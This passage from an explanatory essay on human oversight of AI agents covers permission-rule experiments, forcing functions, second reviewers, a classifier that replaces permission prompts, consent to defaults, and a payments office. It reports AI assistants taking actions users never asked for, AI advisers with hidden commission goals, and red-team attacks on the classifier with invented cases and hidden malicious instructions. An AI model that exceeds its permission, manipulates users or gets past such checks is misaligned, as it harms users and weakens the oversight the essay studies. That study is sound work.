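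The reason this group approved so much is less clear. They saw only the actions that their rules sent back to them, and the people most inclined to refuse may have chosen "never", which could explain some of the high approval rate for prompts. It cannot explain why 60 per cent of all overreach went through in this group, compared with 40 per cent among those who approved each action, because that total includes the overreach that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people who have just written a rule feel that they have dealt with the danger. Yan's data are not enough to test this, but participants in all three groups felt similarly in control.

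Yan recruited some of the rules group later, without random assignment. Among the randomly assigned participants, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, so the late recruits did not cause it. The artificial setting is a more serious limitation, because nobody's money or messages were at stake and the session took about eleven minutes. Eighteen requests hardly give anyone time to tire, so the experiment is weak evidence about whether fewer prompts would help a developer who now answers hundreds.

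Overreach can also be welcome. In the group that decided on every action, 88 per cent let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which many travellers would appreciate. Excluding that call, people approved 32 per cent of overreach prompts in this group and 61 per cent in the rules group, so the gap remains. But a traveller who buys $12 insurance when the assistant suggests it may just like the idea. Before the simulated day, participants had said which actions they would never want. When they were later asked about such an action under an "ask" rule, they approved it 24 times out of 56. Some of these approvals may have been deliberate exceptions and others lapses.

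The experiment suggests that standing permissions can protect someone from her own hurried decisions, but only if they settle the matter beforehand. Yan suggests narrower rules, such as allowing messages to one named person and asking about new recipients, and an interface that shows users which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them. The experiment did not include either.

A "never" rule also depends on software applying it correctly, and people who rely on one need to know that it can fail. In a separate test, Yan used a language model to sort 120 software tools by their descriptions. A "never" rule based on the model's labels would have missed 14 per cent of the tools it should have blocked, and blocked 4 per cent of those it should have let through.

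### Judging before seeing the answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people think before they can accept an automated suggestion. It usually requires them to record their own judgement first, which should prevent anchoring. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises mixed evidence. In tasks with a single decision, such steps reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But in an experiment with 373 participants on predicting violence by psychiatric patients, three versions failed, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking.

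The medical trials are no more encouraging. Physicians who classified heart sounds before seeing the AI's answer did no better when the AI failed than those who didn't. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians made better final decisions when they saw the AI's analysis first.

Judging a case before seeing the AI's advice can prevent anchoring, but it does not correct a false belief about how good the AI is, like the one the heart-sound experimenters gave their participants. Judging first might work better if a hospital also told its physicians how accurate the system had been in the past month.

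Users also resist it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier research in which the steps that best reduced over-reliance were often those people found frustrating or cumbersome. A clerk in a hurry can type anything into the box to get past it.

Recording a first judgement also leaves a trail that others can examine, as Mitchell and colleagues note. An employer could see how often the AI changed an overseer's mind and whether the change was for the better. It would need such records for only a sample of cases, which would limit the annoyance. Mitchell and colleagues also propose asking people a question such as "what evidence would change your mind?" at high-stakes moments, or letting them choose whether and when to see the AI's answer. They do not test whether these steps work with agents.

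### Time, rotation and practice without the AI

Nobody can weigh a disputed claim in eight seconds, though extra time doesn't guarantee that anyone reads the claim. Langer and colleagues list time as a condition of effective oversight but don't estimate how much people need. An employer could find out by giving clerks different amounts of time for the same planted test cases and seeing at what point extra minutes stop improving their decisions.

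More time per case will not keep someone alert all day. Mitchell and colleagues therefore recommend enforced breaks, shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people, and rotation, either between tasks or between versions of the same task with and without AI. These measures don't depend on overseers noticing that they are tired, which tired people may fail to do. But someone who rotates every few weeks may never learn how a particular system tends to fail. Mitchell and colleagues do not compare different schedules, so an employer would have to try them out.

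Practice without AI addresses loss of skill and shows an overseer whether to trust her own judgement over the system's. If she judged 20 cases a month unaided and got 80 per cent right, a year's results would measure her accuracy to within about five percentage points. Old cases are best for this, because a claimant should not get a worse decision so that an overseer can practise.

### A second reviewer

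If two reviewers each miss one in ten errors and their mistakes are independent, together they miss only one in a hundred. In practice their mistakes are rarely independent, because an error that one reviewer misses is often hard for the other to catch too.

In Anthropic's trial of permission prompts, human testers and the company's automated check judged the same 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of them, and the check let 116 through. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, the testers would have refused about 16 of those 116, but Anthropic reports that they refused six. The commands that got past the check were evidently harder for people too.

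A second reviewer is therefore more useful if she has information or skills that the first lacks than if she just looks at the same screen. She should also decide before she learns what the first reviewer decided. Otherwise she may defer to her colleague as readily as to an AI, and the colleague may take less care because someone else will check.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend a second reviewer for consequential actions. An employer that requires a second signature only for overrides discourages refusal, as we saw with nurses who needed a physician's approval. It could instead require the signature for every payment above a certain amount, whichever way the first reviewer decides. Mitchell and colleagues would also bar people from giving approvals that benefit them.

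### Protection for people who refuse

None of these measures helps someone who sees the problem but is afraid to act on it. In the earlier model of Marta's incentives, she refused a proposal only if she thought it more than 40 per cent likely to be bad, because wrong overrides brought discipline and every override needed a signature. Removing the signature alone would lower that threshold to 34 per cent. Cutting the penalty for a wrong override from 5 to 1 alone would lower it to 18 per cent, and doing both would lower it to 10 per cent. With these invented figures, protection from discipline matters more than easier paperwork, though paperwork could matter more if the form were very slow.

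Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful oversight and removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. An employer could promise not to penalise any refusal that an overseer makes in good faith and can explain, even if it turns out to be wrong. Someone outside the line of management could examine patterns in refusals to find any made in bad faith, such as the racist admissions officer's.

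Clerks also have to believe the promise that they won't be punished for refusing. A clerk who has seen a colleague lose working hours after a run of rejections will not be reassured by a new policy document. She might be reassured if the office regularly published how many proposals its clerks refused, including mistaken refusals, and what happened afterwards. Protection alone does little for a clerk who never notices the problem. When reviewers miss planted test cases, Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving them a break, a change of task or retraining, which avoids adding a new reason for fear.

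### Replacing the prompt with an automated check

A company can have software answer most permission prompts instead of helping users answer them better. In March 2026, Claude Code's auto mode, which does this, was an option on Team plans that an administrator had to approve (Help Net Security, *Anthropic trims action approval loop, lets Claude Code make the call*, 2026). On 14 August it became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans (Hall, *PSA*, 9to5Mac, 2026). In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps on those plans.

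In Claude Code's auto mode, a second AI system, a classifier, examines each action before it runs. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to proceed or asks the user. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to asking for manual approval.

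The case for this arrangement is that it stops more harm. In the trial, the classifier's block rate of 89 per cent did not fall as sessions grew longer. If the testers and the classifier had both reviewed every command, and either could have blocked it, they would have blocked 943, only six more than the classifier blocked alone.

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. The AI took a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, and that was at least as serious as deleting data from a live database, in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence than the trial because users had chosen their own mode, the sessions came only from accounts that shared their data, and an AI model graded the harm.

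Anthropic also commissioned outside tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with invented cases, and the share it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent after Anthropic strengthened it. Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested three Claude models in auto mode against hidden malicious instructions, and no attack succeeded. But only 0.09 per cent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks off, so the models themselves provided nearly all of that protection.

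One argument against relying on a classifier instead of prompts is that the user may have information the classifier lacks. A developer may know that a folder holds the only copy of a client's photographs, or that a colleague should not see a draft, but she cannot use that knowledge if no prompt appears. She may also lose track of what the agent is doing and then have to step in after a run of blocked actions, when the situation is most confusing. An attack that gets past the classifier could also work against everyone who uses it, whereas thousands of developers deciding for themselves would make different mistakes.

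Human approval was also supposed to make someone answerable. When a classifier lets a bad command through, the user has not approved it, and the company that built the agent also built the classifier. A log that recorded such commands as "approved" without identifying the approver would hide this.

On balance, the evidence favours the automated check for routine commands. People were often approving these commands without really deciding, and keeping that approval step mainly ensures that there is someone to blame. People might also pay more attention to a few prompts that appear only when something looks wrong, but we cannot assume this. Participants in Yan's second group knew that the assistant asked only about actions it was unsure of, and they still approved 46 per cent of the overreach.

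The argument is weaker for actions that could do serious damage, and Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems. Users' attention is probably most useful for reviewing those changes and the agent's plans, which users reject far more often than its commands.

### Is keeping a default consent?

Vonk (2026) writes in *Auto mode becomes the default in Claude Code* that he had switched to auto mode by June. He consented in advance, knowing what it did and accepting responsibility if it went wrong. He points out that a default also applies to "everyone who never thought about it".

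A person can also consent by leaving a setting alone. Suppose a developer reads Anthropic's notice about the change, considers going back to manual approval and decides not to. She has authorized the classifier as deliberately as Vonk did. Another developer who closes the notice without reading it hasn't authorized anything, but both end up with the same settings. The GDPR rules out this ambiguity for the use of personal data by not accepting silence or inactivity as consent.

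Some default is unavoidable, however. Before August, Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, and most users had probably not chosen that either. People who never think about the setting have not consented to either default. The company has to justify its choice by showing that the default it picked protects them better, which is why independent evidence matters so much.

To delegate approval knowingly, a person needs to know that actions will run without her approval and which kinds of action the automated check is designed to stop. She also needs a rough idea of how often the check fails, because "an automated check reviews each action" could mean that it misses one dangerous command in ten or one in a million. She should also know who will bear the loss when it fails, because her consent does not cover customers or colleagues. She doesn't need to understand how the check works,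 just as a patient can consent to surgery without understanding surgical technique.

An employer may also decide for her, since administrators can set the default for a whole organisation or turn auto mode off. Anthropic describes one company, Garner Health, that made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. That may be a sensible policy, but it does not show that all 550 agreed to it.

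A user can easily leave auto mode, since pressing Shift+Tab returns Claude Code to manual approval. But many users have standing permissions that let almost any shell command run. Auto mode suspends these permissions so that the classifier still reviews the commands, and the permissions apply again when the user leaves auto mode. Someone who switches back to regain control might therefore find that many commands run without the classifier's review or her own. The software should show her these permissions when she switches, and let her delete them.

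No setting can recall an email the agent has already sent. Standing permissions could also expire after a few months, or when the company replaces the underlying model, so that users have to renew them. Renewals would have to be infrequent, or users would click through them without thinking.

### Disclosure, delay and a person to talk to

People who ask an AI about their own lives depend on how the company designs the AI and on what else is available, since they have no employer to rearrange the work for them.

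Disclosure helps most when it tells people something they could not find out for themselves. Sabour and colleagues' participants could hardly tell an adviser with a hidden goal from a neutral one, so Marta probably wouldn't guess that her debt adviser earns a commission. A general warning, like the one in Luettgau and colleagues' trial, is less useful. The adviser should state the amount of its commission before it recommends the loan, and tell Marta that her existing lender may agree to freeze the interest. Even then, she has to be able to act on the information, such as by calling the lender.

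A delay before an irreversible step gives her time to make that call. It also allows time for the effect of persuasion to fade, though Hackenburg and colleagues checked only months later, so their results don't show how much would remain the next morning.

What happens when the delay ends should also depend on the action. Yan proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, after which an agent goes ahead unless the user cancels. For a loan, it is safer if nothing happens unless Marta says yes again the next day. Delays are also useful before messages that might end a friendship. Urgent care should not be delayed, because a cooling-off period could kill Daniel if the chatbot advises him to go to hospital with his chest pain.

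Referral to a person works only if the user can reach and afford that person. For Daniel, a useful referral would name a clinic that is open today and give its price. An organisation that replaces its own staff with a chatbot also has to keep a counter or telephone line that gives the same service without a much longer wait. Keeping one costs money, but without it, chatbot users may have no acceptable alternative.

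Langer and colleagues also mention a control room from which trained staff could watch conversations between patients and therapy chatbots, and intervene. This could help someone who is too unwell to ask for a person. But patients would lose some privacy, and staff who watched hundreds of ordinary conversations to find one dangerous one would face the same problem as baggage screeners. The seminar report suggests the idea but describes no trial of it. The remedies that overseers use may also not work for users. *AI Watchdog* reports no known test of cognitive forcing against manipulation in long conversations with an AI.

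### A day in the payments office

Suppose the AI sends Marta 100 proposals a day, and she has five hours to read them. That gives her three minutes for each, but a doubtful claim takes nine. The council can solve this with a standing permission that lets small payments go out automatically to people whose details have not changed. It adopts the permission in its own name, because the money is the council's and Marta should not have to answer for payments she never saw. Large payments, new bank accounts and all proposals to withhold money still go to her. If this leaves her with 30 claims, she can read them and three randomly chosen automatic payments in about five hours.

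The random sample is a slow check. At three claims a day, Marta checks about 60 a month. Even if she never missed an error, she would have to find none for five months before the council could be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 per cent of the automatic payments were wrong. If the rule is new, the council should sample more than three claims a day.

Her screen shows the facts before the recommendation. The facts come directly from the records, so a colleague cannot hide a changed bank account by rewriting a summary. For a few claims a day, the screen hides the recommendation until she enters her own answer. Approving and refusing take the same number of clicks. One afternoon a month, she works through old claims without the AI, and every few weeks she spends a day answering claimants' calls. The auditor plants test cases and reports the results for the whole team.

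The manager no longer sees how often Marta disagrees with the system, and the council doesn't penalise an honest refusal she can explain. A second clerk, who hasn't seen her decision, reviews the largest payments and every proposal to withhold a family's rent money. If the two clerks disagree about the rent, the council keeps paying it until a third person has read the file.
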